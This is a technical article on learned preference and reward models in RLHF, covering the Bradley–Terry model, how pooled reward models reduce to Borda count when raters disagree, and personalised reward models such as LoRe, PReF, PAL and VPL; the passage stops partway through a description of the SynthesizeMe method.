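# Learned preference models as reward and ranking signals when human raters disagree

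## How human ratings become a training signal

A learned preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of two outputs of an AI system people will prefer, or what score they will give to a single output. Developers need such models because they can't write an explicit formula for much of what they want from an answer, such as tact, clarity and the right amount of detail. People can judge fairly easily which of two replies strikes a better tone for somebody panicking about tomorrow's presentation, but during training the system produces far more text than anybody could read. Developers therefore collect a set of human judgements, fit a model to them, and use its predictions in place of human ratings during training.

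Raters are the people who judge an AI system's outputs, and they may be paid annotators, ordinary users or volunteers. A preference model is called a reward model when its score is used to train an AI system or to choose among the system's outputs. Raters often disagree, but developers usually fit a single reward model to everyone's ratings without regard to who gave which. Most of the difficulties in this subject start with this model, called a pooled reward model.

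The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps: train a language model to answer questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). OpenAI's InstructGPT established this procedure in 2022. RLHF is now one stage of a longer process that also includes training on problems with checkable answers. Other AI models now supply some of the preference labels, though nobody outside the companies that train these models knows what share.

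### What a rater does

A rater sees a prompt and, typically, two responses, and chooses the better one. In an example from Lambert, a user asks how to improve their sleep quality. One response is a single sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room. The other is a formatted plan with headings, quick fixes for tonight and daily habits. Neither is wrong, and the rater's choice records only which one they preferred. In some comparisons both responses are bad, but the model can still learn something from the choice.

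Some rating forms offer five points, from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. An early Anthropic project used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. Developers usually reduce the rating to a win for one side, so most of this detail never reaches the reward model. A rater who slightly prefers A then contributes the same data point as one who finds B useless. Meta kept some of this information when it trained Llama 2 by adding a margin to the training formula, which pushed the reward model to widen the score gap when raters strongly preferred one response.

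Raters also make this choice as part of a job, following instructions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists cultural context, time pressure and ambiguity among the influences on a label, and notes that a rater may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. Lambert considers it an open question whether professional raters report their own preferences or the ones their instructions describe.

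### From comparisons to a score

The step from choices to numbers rests on an assumption that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model every response has a hidden strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths combined. If we write each strength as the exponential of a score r, the chance that people prefer response a to response b becomes

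P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give an even chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 4 means nothing until there is another response to the same prompt to set beside it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly calls a reward model a proxy and denies that it is an absolute measuring device.

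To build the reward model, developers usually take the question-answering model from the first step and attach a small layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and response into one number. For each comparison in the data they compute the score of the chosen response and the score of the rejected one, and apply the loss

−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is about 0.13 when the model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores it 2 points below. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, usually in a single pass through the data, since further passes tend to make the model memorise it. This is logistic regression on score differences. The model is useful because it applies the same weights to every prompt, so it can also score responses that no rater has seen.

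### The score as a reward and as a ranking

In reinforcement learning the system in training is the policy, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the higher-scoring ones. Left alone this goes wrong, since the score is only a stand-in for what people like and a policy can drift into odd text where the score is high and the quality poor. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift and maximise

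average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy and π_ref the model at the start of this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting ones, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible policy has an exact form, which Lambert derives:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

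The new probability of each response is its starting probability multiplied by exp(score/β), then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. The policy stays close to the starting probabilities when β is large, but when β is small, even modest differences in score largely determine the new probabilities.

In best-of-n selection, the system generates n candidate responses, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The language model itself doesn't change. Companies often use similar techniques in the expensive tiers of their chatbots, where they use extra computation on one answer. The choice depends only on the order of the scores, not on the size of the gaps between them, which matters a great deal in the formula above.

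Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best policy to express the scores in terms of that policy. The gap between two responses' scores then equals β times the difference in how much the policy has raised each response's log-probability over its starting value, since Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. Developers can put this expression straight into the Bradley–Terry loss. The policy still implicitly defines a reward model, with the same assumption about raters.

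### Noise and disagreement

Suppose 1,000 raters compare the two answers about sleep and 700 choose the formatted plan. If the model scores the plan higher by d, the average loss is −0.7 ln σ(d) − 0.3 ln σ(−d). This loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.7, so the fitted gap is d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) states more generally that training moves the model's predicted win probabilities until they match the win rates in the data.

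Scores can always match the raters' split on a single pair exactly, but they may not be able to match the splits on several pairs at once. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If each of those preferences ran 70–30, the score would have to drop by 0.85 from A to B, again from B to C, and again from C back to A, which is impossible because A has only one score.

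The 70–30 result has a more basic problem, which appears with a single pair. All 1,000 raters might be alike, each with about a 70% chance of choosing the plan on any given day. Or 700 might be certain they prefer the plan and 300 equally certain they prefer the single sentence. The first case is noise and the second is disagreement, but the pooled model fits a gap of 0.85 to both. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for the cause of both, meaning anything that affects a rater's judgement but is missing from the model's input, such as a lapse of attention or the rater's identity.

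*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices cannot separate noise from lasting disagreement, however many are collected, so a better way of fitting the same data would not help. The paper counts a vote for one side as +1 and for the other as −1, and defines three quantities for each question. The average vote is μ, which is 0.4 for a 70–30 split. Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance between raters in their own average vote. α is the share of answers that would have been a tie, a refusal or "no preference" if the form had allowed it. Forced choices determine μ exactly, but α can take any value up to 1 − |μ|, and τ any value up to 1 − α − μ². For a 70–30 split, persistent disagreement could therefore be anywhere from zero to 0.84.

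Asking the same rater twice resolves the ambiguity. Two raters disagree with each other more often than one rater contradicts their own earlier answer, and Saravanan and colleagues show that the two rates differ by exactly τ/2. Their formulas give the following results for the sleep question.

| Who the raters are | Two different raters disagree | The same rater, asked twice, disagrees | Would say "no preference" if allowed |
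|---|---|---|---|
| All lean 70% towards the plan | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| 70% always want the plan, 30% never do | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% always want the plan, 60% do not care and toss a coin | 42% | 30% | 60% |

All three populations vote 70–30, but the right response differs. If the disagreement is noise, it makes sense to average it away and train towards the plan. If it is a real split, there is a reason to treat users differently, and if most people are indifferent, it may be better to ask the user or leave the matter alone. In simulations with 512 anonymous votes per question, Saravanan and colleagues found that a rule using only those votes chose among these responses at close to chance level. The rule became reliable when they added repeat questions and a "no preference" option. They built the simulated raters from their own proofs, so the simulations confirm the mathematics but don't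 show how common each kind of disagreement is among real people.

*WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark of AI video generators, offers a little evidence on how much of the disagreement between raters is lasting. Seven raters compared pairs of clips, and one of them judged all 750 pairs twice. That rater's two passes agreed 89.7% of the time, while different raters agreed on average only 66.9% of the time. If that rater is typical, raters contradict themselves about 10% of the time and disagree with each other about 33% of the time, so roughly two thirds of the disagreement would be lasting. One rater is little basis for assuming that. People also remember their earlier answers, and a rater who repeats a choice from memory appears more consistent than he is. The τ/2 formula assumes that this does not happen.

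Few datasets permit even this rough calculation, because few preference datasets keep each rater's labels. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between groups of raters, could not use HelpSteer2, a large open dataset from Nvidia, because it contains averaged scores and no record of who gave them. Repeats show how much lasting disagreement there is on one question, but little about which tastes go together in the same person. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a result that recovering hidden types of rater requires raters to rank three or more responses rather than choose between two.

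### Where differences between people can enter

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, split preference modelling into two problems: extending known preferences to new outputs, and deciding how to combine different people's preferences. They argue that RLHF research has worked almost exclusively on the first problem, which is reasonable only if raters do not disagree in ways that matter. Differences between people can enter a system through the predictor, the rule for combining preferences, or the optimisation step in training.

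Designing a preference model involves choosing its inputs and what it predicts. A pooled reward model takes a prompt and a response as input. If it also takes information about the rater, it can give the same response a high score for one person and a low score for another.

An aggregation rule turns many people's preferences, or many predicted rewards, into one score, ranking or policy. It might take the average, prioritize the worst-off person, or require support from opposing groups. If a team pools its data without choosing a rule, the loss function determines one, which Siththaranjan and colleagues identified as the Borda count, a voting rule.

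Optimisation can then turn a moderate majority into near-unanimity. Say the starting model writes the plan and the single sentence equally often, and the reward model scores the plan 0.85 higher. With β at 1, the best policy writes the plan 70% of the time, which matches its share of the vote. With β at 0.5, it writes the plan 84% of the time, and at 0.1 the odds in favour of the plan are about 4,800 to 1. Best-of-n selection has a similar effect. With ten candidates, it returns the single sentence only if all ten are the single sentence, which happens about one time in a thousand, and the result would be the same if the vote had been 51–49 instead of 70–30. This does no harm if the 30% was noise, but if it was 300 people who wanted something else, they will now almost never get it.

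There are two main ways to build a predictor that takes such people into account, and they suit different situations. A personalised predictor takes information about the rater as input and predicts that rater's judgement. This works well for the sleep question because each user reads a separate reply. A user who has picked the short answer the last ten times can get another short answer without affecting the user who likes headings.

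A consensus predictor estimates how widely an output would be accepted across groups that usually disagree. For example, a city council might want an AI system to draft one statement on car-free streets to send to every household. The council can't tailor the text to drivers or cyclists, and a draft that delights 70% of residents and enrages the rest may be worse than one that nearly everybody can accept.

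Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, warn against inferring that a system covers the views in a population because it is accurate about individual users. They also warn against the reverse inference, using a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, one choosing option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates predicts the overall 50–50 split perfectly but is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

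## What a single reward model computes when raters disagree

When no set of scores can match all of the raters' splits, training a pooled reward model produces a compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that, under idealised conditions, the model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule in which each ballot gives an option one point for every option ranked below it.

### Hidden context

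Their analysis gives every option a utility u(a, z), the worth of option a in hidden context z, such as who the rater is or which instructions they were following. The model receives only p(a, b), the share of comparisons in which people choose a over b.

Different instructions can create hidden context even when raters have identical tastes. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, some comparisons record which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of comparison and on both together, then tested them on pairs of responses, one safe and one that complied with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

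| Training data | Jailbroken response scored higher | Agreement with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model landed in between on safety, although every comparison in its data followed one standard or the other.

In the original dataset, most of the harmful prompts came with harmlessness comparisons, so a model could infer from the prompt which standard to apply. To hide this context, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite standard. Hidden context may therefore do less damage in practice when the prompt contains some of it. For example, when raters write their own prompts, the wording may reveal something about them.

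### Why the scores follow the Borda count

An option's Borda count, expressed as a rate, is the average chance that a rater prefers it to another option. Under the theorem, the fitted scores rank options in the same order as their Borda counts. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly from all the options, and a model that can give any option any score.

The proof is short. At the lowest point of the loss, no small change to any score improves the fit. For the Bradley–Terry loss this gives one equation for each option a:

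λ · r(a) + Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c),

where both sums run over every other option c. The right-hand side adds up how often raters choose a over each of its opponents. The sum on the left adds up how often the model predicts they will. λ is the weight of a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a solution even if one option always wins. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, describe the equation as matching average win rates. Apart from the effect of the penalty, the model gets each option's average right, but it may be wrong about individual pairs.

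Suppose a has a higher score than b. The model predicts that a beats each remaining option more often than b does, and that a beats b more than half the time. The left-hand side is therefore larger for a than for b. Since the two sides are equal, raters must also choose a more often overall, so the option with the higher score always has the higher Borda count.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues showed in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) that DPO's implicit scores rank responses in the same order as a single reward model's scores.

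### The winner depends on what else is in the data

Suppose we add a third response to the earlier question about sleep. A is the formatted plan, B is the single sentence, and C, the new response, is a clumsier version of B. Of the raters, 60% rank them A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

A beats B by 60–40 and beats C by the same margin, so A wins every head-to-head contest. Its Borda count is 0.6. B wins 40% of the time against A and always against C, for an average of 0.7. C averages 0.2. The reward model therefore puts B first, even though 60% of raters like A best. Solving the equations without a penalty gives scores of about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, which lead to these predictions:

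| Comparison | Raters who choose the first option | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model is wrong about all three pairs, but the errors cancel for each option. A's predicted win rate is too low against B and too high against C, and the average is exactly 0.6.

There is a case for B, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of raters rank A last. But B wins only because the data include C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A wins 60–40. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern of preferences in an example with five people choosing a colour, and calls the result counterintuitive. A beats every other option head to head, which makes it what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to select such a winner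 among the known defects of Borda-like methods.

Near-copies like C are easy to produce by accident, since language models write most of the responses that raters compare. Procaccia and colleagues tested the effect of near-copies using descriptions of Paris. They had GPT-4o mini write the descriptions and simulate three types of rater, who valued food, art and romance differently. A standard reward model gave romantic descriptions the highest average score, but when the researchers added near-duplicates to the data, descriptions of art scored highest instead. They propose giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others. With this correction, adding the near-duplicates barely changed the scores. Because the raters were simulated and the duplicates were added deliberately, the test provides little evidence about how often this happens in ordinary training data.

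The learned ranking also depends on how often each response appears in the data, even when there are no duplicates. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three responses and two equally common types of user. Raising the third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. This happens even with unlimited comparisons, so collecting more data wouldn't help.

To see whether real opinions behave this way, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys and estimated how much each political group valued each answer. For 306 questions, or 20%, some change in how often each answer appeared in comparisons would alter the Borda ranking, and for 136 it would change the winner. In half of the cases where the ranking could change, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability between answers was enough. These results suggest that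 the problem isn't confined to contrived examples, though they depend on the model used to infer group preferences, because the survey respondents never compared answers in pairs.

### When the theorem's conditions fail

A real reward model can't set each response's score independently, because it applies the same weights to every response. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple version of this restriction, in which each response is a fixed list of features and its score is a weighted sum of them. Changing a weight to correct the ranking of one pair also changes the score of every other response with that feature.

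They proved that a Bradley–Terry fit under this restriction can violate Pareto optimality, which requires the ranking to put a above b whenever every rater prefers a to b. An unrestricted Borda count always meets this requirement, so a restricted model can do worse than Borda. The restricted model can also fail to return a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, even when it can express one. The proofs use specially constructed cases with fixed features, but training a neural network can change the features. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) credits Hollender and Kraiczy with a reweighted Bradley–Terry loss that meets both requirements.

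Dai and Fleisig point out that in real data, each rater sees only a few of the possible responses, each response reaches only a few raters, and there is no guarantee of which raters judge which responses. A response's win rate therefore depends on who judged it and which responses it was compared with. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral "human preference", because the sampling scheme, the assumed model of raters and the loss function all shape the score.

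### Strong preferences count for less

Even a perfect Borda count does not measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and would rather see something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less.

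Suppose 20% of students would gain 10 units of utility from a mention of the grant and the other 80% would lose 1 unit by having to read past it. Including it raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But 80% of the comparisons go against it, so the fitted score gap is ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39. The gap would be the same if the 20% gained 1,000 units each. Optimisation then magnifies the gap. With β at 0.1, a policy that initially mentioned the grant half the time would end up mentioning it about once in a million responses.

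An identity in the same paper explains what happens to strong preferences in general:

Borda count of a = average over z of F_z(u(a, z)).

F_z(x) is the share of options worth less than x in context z, with ties counted as half. (This version also compares each option with itself, which doesn't affect the order.) The Borda count therefore replaces each rater's utility with a percentile. A response that a rater prefers to 90% of the alternatives contributes 0.9, whether the rater finds it slightly better or much better than those alternatives. If a rater's utilities follow a bell curve, moving from the average to one standard deviation above it adds 34 percentile points, but moving from two standard deviations above average to three adds only 2.

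This isn't always a defect. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Suppose 1% of users would each gain 100 units of utility from a piece of vicious content and the other 99% would each lose 0.9. The content would raise average utility by about 0.1, so a system that maximised average utility would produce it. Percentiles limit how much any one person can count, which protects the majority here but hurts the low-income students in the grant example.

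Shirali and colleagues describe a case where it is harder to say which rule is right. One type of user strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. If the types are equally common, long and short summaries tie for the highest average utility, but the Borda count ranks medium ones first. The researchers call this "mediocrity promotion". If everybody must read the same summary, though, the medium one may still be a reasonable choice, because neither of the first two groups gets the version it likes least.

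### When pooling recovers the average, and when nothing can

A pooled model ranks options by average utility if individual deviations from each option's average are independent across options and have the same distribution for every option. This also assumes a mild technical requirement, which normal and uniform distributions meet. Under these conditions, an option with a higher average utility is more likely than one with a lower average to be preferred over any given opponent, so it also has a higher Borda count.

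Random errors of judgement may come close to meeting this condition, but lasting tastes usually won't. Someone who dislikes headings will dislike them in many responses, so their deviations aren't independent. In the grant example, the deviations also differ greatly in size between options. When the chatbot includes the information, they are +8.8 for the low-income students and −2.2 for everyone else, but they are zero for everyone when it doesn't. The condition is sufficient for the right order but not necessary, so breaking it doesn't always produce the wrong one.

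Pooling can misrank options even when the majority agrees with the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with three options. For 60% of people, option a is worth 10, and for the rest it is worth 0. For 90% of people, option b is worth 3, and for the rest it is worth 1. Option c is worth 2 to everybody. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers the option with the higher average in every pair. Option a wins 60% of comparisons against each of the others, while b wins 40% against a and 90% against c. The pooled model ranks options by Borda count, which here is the average of these win rates. That is 0.6 for a and 0.65 for b, so the model puts b first.

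A better algorithm can't solve the problem in general, because the comparisons don't record how strongly each person prefers an option. To prove this, Siththaranjan and colleagues compare two populations. In both, option a is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, option b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the others, for an average of 1. In the second, b is worth 1 to half and −3 to the others, for an average of −1. Both populations split 50–50 between a and b, so any algorithm that sees only the comparisons must give them the same ranking, and that ranking will be wrong for at least one of them.

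Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters make fewer mistakes when they care more, so a rater's error rate reveals the size of their preference. Pooling raters' choices destroys most of this information. A rater whose scores for two options differ by 10 picks the preferred one 99.995% of the time. Doubling that gap to 20 hardly changes the pooled percentages, but it adds 5 to the average gap of a two-person population. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with two Bradley–Terry raters and two options, the error in the estimated average can be arbitrarily large. Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility result to any continuous formula that links scores to choices. These results mean that no method works for every population, but they don't rule out success under further assumptions. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge earlier positive results that require enough different options.

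More information from raters can help. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected over 25,000 judgements. They point out that almost everyone will choose a response without a spelling mistake over one with it, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice, so a Bradley–Terry model gives both improvements about the same value. Asking for payments can reveal the difference in value, and the labellers reported that each answer took only about 6–10% longer. But Whitfill and Slocum aimed to capture a single developer's preferences. Using payments to weigh one person's interests against another's requires a common unit. They rescale each labeller's answers to the same spread, which in effect assumes that everybody cares equally strongly overall.

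Shirali and colleagues instead use information about who is choosing. Suppose every type of user judges the same pair and each follows the Bradley–Terry model. The odds that they all choose a rather than all choose b are then

e^(sum over types of [r(a) − r(b)]),

and the exponent is the number of types times the average score gap. Unanimous judgements therefore reveal the average reward. The price is that the method throws away every pair on which the types disagree. With more than three types, the researchers prove, any loss function that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the best policy for the average must do the same, provided it depends on the responses only through the policy and its starting model.

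One test of the method used HH-RLHF with three invented types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A pooled reward model put responses in the same order as the average reward in 89.6% of test cases, and training on unanimous judgements raised this to 93.9%. For DPO, the figure rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. Pooling therefore lowered agreement by only about four percentage points, but the three types were equally common, so the test did not include a small group with a lot at stake.

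## Models that predict one rater's preferences

The two answers about sleep show what a personalised predictor can gain from knowing the rater. Suppose one rater picks the single sentence over the formatted plan 73% of the time, and a second picks it 18% of the time. A pooled reward model predicts the average, 46%, for both. If a chatbot must give both raters the same answer, its best option is the plan, which matches the user's choice 54% of the time. If it knows who is asking, it can give the single sentence to the first rater and the plan to the second, which raises the match rate to 77%. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use this kind of comparison to show that knowing the user never lowers the best achievable match rate, and raises it whenever users differ over which answer is better.

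Training a reward model usually takes thousands of comparisons, but one person may supply only ten. The designs below therefore learn most of the model from many people's ratings and fit only a small part of it to each person.

### Shared features and personal weights

In the reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues, a neural network scores each response on a set of features that are the same for everyone. Each person has a list of weights, which show how much that person cares about each feature. Person h's reward for response y to prompt x is the inner product of the two lists:

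r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y) = w_h1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_hd φ_d(x, y).

Suppose there are two features, brevity and detail, and that the single sentence scores (1, 0) and the plan (0, 1). The first rater has weights (2, 1), so the single sentence is worth 2 and the plan 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gap of 1 means the first rater has a 73% chance of preferring the single sentence. The second rater has weights (0.5, 2), so the gap is −1.5 and the chance is 18%. The same weights can be used to score answers that neither rater has judged. A short summary followed by some explanation might score (0.8, 0.7). It would be worth 2.3 to the first rater, who would prefer it to the single sentence, and 1.8 to the second, who would still prefer the plan.

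In a real model nobody names the features in advance. Barreto and colleagues replace the final layer of a language model with d outputs, one for each feature, and give every rater in the data a list of d weights. Training adjusts the features and the weights together to lower the average of

−ln σ(w_h · [φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected)]).

The data must show which comparisons came from the same rater, but an arbitrary number can replace the rater's name. Raters don't have to explain their choices. If the number of features, d, is too small, the features can't capture how raters differ. If d is too large, the model can turn into a separate reward model for each rater, which is of little use for predicting a new rater's preferences.

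Barreto and colleagues took an existing pooled reward model and refitted only its final layer for each rater. The raters were simulated, and they liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. The refitted model predicted new raters' choices about as well as the pooled model did without refitting. A feature that half the raters like and half dislike doesn't help predict the average choice, so pooled training does little to make the model learn it. The model has to learn such features from training that distinguishes between raters.

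Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) arrived at the same architecture in *LoRe* by starting from recommender systems. Preferences can be arranged in a table with a row for each person and a column for each item, where each cell holds the item's worth to that person. Most cells are empty, but if people's tastes combine a few common patterns, the table is low-rank and the filled cells are enough to estimate the rest. Language models can produce far too many responses to give each one a column, so Bose and colleagues use a network to compute each pattern's value for any response. In the simplest version, they freeze an existing reward model and train one new layer on its internal representation, a list of 4,096 numbers. With ten patterns, that would mean about 41,000 shared parameters and ten for each person.

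LoRe also requires a person's weights to be non-negative and to sum to one, so each personal reward is a weighted average of the shared ones. The model can therefore represent someone who dislikes headings only if one of the shared rewards penalises headings. The training loss averages over each rater's comparisons before summing across raters, so someone who rated 500 pairs has no more influence on the shared rewards than someone who rated five.

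Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) use the same linear form in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. Their method, PReF, focuses on making training stable. The model multiplies two unknowns, the features and the weights, and training can settle on a poor combination that depends on its random starting values. They instead record the raters' choices as ones and zeros in a table of raters and response pairs, and apply singular value decomposition, a standard technique for finding the patterns that account for most of the variation in a table. These patterns provide the starting values, which ordinary training then refines. They also penalise large weights, because doubling every feature and halving every weight would leave all the predictions unchanged.

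### Fitting a new person

For a new rater, the developer freezes the features and fits only that person's weights. This is a logistic regression with a handful of unknowns, and because the problem is convex, the fitting can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

How well the model can estimate the newcomer's weights depends on which comparisons she answers. Say she compares a brief answer with a detailed one ten times and picks the brief one eight times. Without a penalty on the weights, her fitted weight on brevity exceeds her fitted weight on detail by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. But a weight of 2 on brevity and 0.61 on detail fits these answers as well as a weight of 0 on brevity and −1.39 on detail. To distinguish these possibilities, she has to judge a different kind of comparison, such as an answer with both qualities against an answer with neither.

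PReF chooses such questions automatically. If d is the difference between two responses' features, the uncertainty about which one the person prefers is, up to a common factor,

√(dᵀ H⁻¹ d), where H = Σ σ′ d_s d_sᵀ + βI.

The sum runs over the questions already answered, I is the identity matrix and β is the strength of the penalty on the weights. Each answer adds to H in the direction of the features it compared, which lowers the uncertainty in that direction. The factor σ′, the slope of the logistic function at the predicted gap, is largest when the prediction is 50–50, so a question with an obvious answer adds little. With β at 1, the newcomer's ten answers reduce the uncertainty about another comparison of brief with detailed from 1.41 to 0.65. The uncertainty about comparing a response that has both qualities with one that has neither stays at 1.41, so that comparison should come next.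 PReF generates a pair of responses that differ in the most uncertain direction, asks the person to choose, refits the weights and repeats. Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 questions are enough.

### Ideal points and prototypes

A linear model with length as a feature represents each person as wanting either longer or shorter answers, but many people want something in between. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) accounts for this with the ideal-point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed. Each response has a position in a space, each person has an ideal position, and people tend to choose the response closer to their ideal. Someone whose ideal answer is 150 words long will prefer that length to either 40 or 400 words. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that political scientists have long used ideal points to describe differences in preference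 with a few dimensions.

The ideal-point model is closer to the linear one than it first appears. If f(y) is the position of a response and a is a person's ideal point, then

−‖f(y) − a‖² = 2a · f(y) − ‖f(y)‖² − ‖a‖².

The last term is the same for every response, so it can't affect a choice. The other terms form a weighted sum of features, with 2a as the personal weights, plus one extra feature that has the same weight for every rater. A linear model can therefore reproduce a preference for medium-length responses if one of its learned features is the square of the length.

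PAL learns K typical ideal points, called prototypes, and places each person at a weighted average of them. To fit a new person, it finds K non-negative weights that sum to one. Before the person has made any choices, it can start from the average weights of the people already fitted. In a second version of PAL, the ideal point depends on the prompt, so the same person can want a brief reply about sleep and a long one about a tax return. Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of LoRe.

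*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses a cruder method for when each person has supplied too little data to learn personal weights. The method sorts people into clusters and learns one reward model for each cluster. A cluster's model is wrong about anyone who differs from the other members, but its estimates are less noisy because it learns from far more comparisons.

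### Inferring a latent vector

Variational preference learning (VPL) replaces the fitting step with a second neural network. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) trains an encoder that takes a few of a person's labelled pairs and returns a probability distribution over a latent (not directly observed) vector z, which represents the hidden context behind the person's choices. The reward model takes z and the response as inputs and can combine them in any way that a neural network can express, whereas a linear model can only take a weighted sum.

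Ideally, training would maximise the probability of each person's choices averaged over all possible values of z. Computing that average exactly is infeasible, so Poddar and colleagues maximise a quantity that can never exceed its logarithm:

average over z of ln σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z)) − KL(q(z | pairs) ‖ p(z)).

Here q is the distribution the encoder returns, and p is the prior, a fixed distribution that describes a rater for whom the system has no data. Training averages this quantity over the raters in the data.

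The first term measures how well the model predicts the person's choices. Training draws a value of z from q and uses it to score both responses, and the term is larger when the chosen response scores higher. Since z comes from the encoder, the encoder learns to extract whatever information in the pairs helps predict the person's other choices.

The second term penalizes that information, and the penalty grows as q moves away from the prior. Suppose z is a single number and the prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The penalty is zero if the encoder returns this same curve, 0.82 if it returns a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and 3.81 if it returns a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The encoder therefore gives a precise estimate for a person only if this improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Bose and colleagues point out another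 benefit of the spread in z, which is that the reward model has to give sensible scores across the whole latent space, including parts where no rater in the training data sits. But if the penalty is too large relative to the improvement in predictions, the encoder can end up returning the same curve for everyone.

The system fits a new person by passing their pairs through the encoder once, without changing any parameters. This is quick, but the encoder can only use patterns it learned during training. Bose and colleagues found that VPL's latent vectors changed little with more examples, while refitted LoRe weights continued to improve. One advantage of VPL is that a wide distribution shows that the estimate for a person is uncertain, and Poddar and colleagues use this to choose informative questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for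 LLM Personalization* (2026) combines a similar variational method with the factorised rewards of LoRe and PReF.

Poddar and colleagues also use a form of pairwise classification that keeps every person's rewards within the same bounds. Otherwise, the fitted gaps between scores can be much larger for one person than for another, which causes trouble when one policy has to serve them all.

### Profiles written in words

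The personal part of the model can also be a piece of text. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) write a description of a user from that user's past choices and put it in the prompt of a language model used as the judge. They designed the method for people with about 5 to 15 comparisons. Besides being scarce, this data doesn't include the reasons for a user's choices. A user who picked the single sentence about sleep may have liked its brevity or its mention of caffeine.

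The method has three steps:

1. A language model receives some of the user's past comparisons without the answers. For each one it writes an explanation of which response the user might prefer, and then makes a prediction. The system discards the explanations that led to a wrong prediction. It repeats this with ten random subsets of the comparisons and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts other choices by the same user, which it has held back for checking.
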